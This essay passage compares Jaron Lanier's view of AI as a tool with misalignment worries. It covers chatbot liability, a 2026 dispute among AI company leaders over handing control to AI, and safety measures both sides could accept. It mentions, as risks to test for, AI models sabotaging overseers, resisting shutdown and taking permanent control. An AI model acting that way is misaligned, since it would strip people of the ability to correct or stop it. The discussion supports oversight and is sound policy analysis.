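For chatbots, Lanier's framing could backfire. A company's lawyer could agree that the output is a mash-up and argue that the company should be immune because other people wrote the words. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a court could reject that argument because these systems frequently generate new content. The paper also warns against denying immunity to every AI product, since the rule could spread to other technologies, and against penalising companies for using human feedback to reduce false statements.

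Lanier would reject the lawyer's argument. In a conversation with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, covered in TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI*, he said that people who assign responsibility to technology "undo civilization". But to hold the company responsible, a court has to treat it as the maker of the output, no matter how many strangers supplied the words.

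Liability works well against manipulation, which leaves identifiable victims and a company to sue. It also gives companies some reason to guard against misalignment, but that incentive becomes less adequate as the possible damage grows. A company worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $10 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

### Does reverence lead people to give up control?

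Lanier thinks people who treat their own technology "as if it were a new God", as he put it to The Creative Process, will stop using their judgement. A public quarrel in November 2026 gives some evidence for this. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. An old company slide, made public during a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

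That February, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta now objected to any "handover" of society, and Altman said people should have agency over the future. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mills also quotes him as having said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

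The slide supports Lanier, but people's argument for handing over decisions does not depend on reverence for machines. They say that if self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it makes sense to let the cars drive. People stopped employing lift operators for similar reasons.

Relying on an AI system is sensible, rather than an abdication, if somebody can check the results, reverse the decision and answer for it. Anyone can count road deaths, but nobody can check whether an AI system has shared out a country's wealth correctly, because people disagree about what correct would mean. Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing is roughly the same, but some decisions are both, such as ranking patients for a kidney transplant, which is a task that also determines who may die.

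The quarrel also suggests that companies can adopt Lanier's description of AI without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same things. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but Suleyman, who agrees with Lanier about machines that seem conscious, sided with him against the slogans.

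People can also lose control through convenience. The Straits Times reports that by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code. A programmer doesn't need special beliefs about AI to accept code that works. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. This is close to what Lanier called mass incompetence, and it could happen even to people who think of AI as an ordinary tool.

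Belief in very powerful AI can also make people more cautious. In the same reply, Amodei said that companies may need limits on using AI to build the next AI without enough human supervision. So the dispute shows that reverence and a willingness to give up control can occur together, as they did on the slide, but not that one usually produces the other.

### What both sides could support

Lanier and the people who worry about misalignment could agree on a good deal of this, for different reasons:

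| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses | Who has reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Off switches and permissions that an agent cannot reach | Misalignment | Both |
| Human approval, from a separate device, for risky actions | Misalignment and misuse | Both |
| A company that must answer for what its system does | Manipulation | Both |
| No training or design that rewards time spent | Manipulation | Both |
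| No products that claim to have feelings | Self-deception | Mainly Lanier |
| Naming and paying contributors | Self-deception | Lanier |
| Tests for sabotage and resistance to shutdown | Misalignment | Misalignment researchers |
| A pause before any accident has happened | Misalignment | Misalignment researchers |

They could also agree on building narrower systems. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Lanier would not sign. In the Foresight Institute's *Will AI replace us or help us thrive?*, he distinguishes "Tool AI" from "Replacement AI". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in another Foresight Institute interview, argues for limiting AI to particular tasks because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely. Lanier wants people to treat AI as a tool, and Aguirre and Yampolskiy want companies to make sure it remains one. A builder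 could satisfy all three with a program that only reads medical scans. An agent with a bank account and open-ended instructions would not satisfy Aguirre or Yampolskiy, even if people called it a tool.

Misalignment researchers have no particular reason to want contributors paid, though nothing in their argument counts against it. If Lanier believes that a model only mixes what people have made, he has little reason to fund tests of whether a model would sabotage its overseers. But such tests cost little compared with training a model, and he could support them in case he is wrong.

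Builders and regulators would find it hardest to agree on when to stop using a system. Regulators grounded the 737 Max only after its second crash, when 346 people had died in the two accidents, and aviation has become very safe by learning from accidents in this way. Lanier's approach suits dangers that cause damage people can investigate and trace to a cause. Researchers who fear that a misaligned system could take control permanently want it stopped before it does any damage, because afterwards there might be nobody able to stop it.
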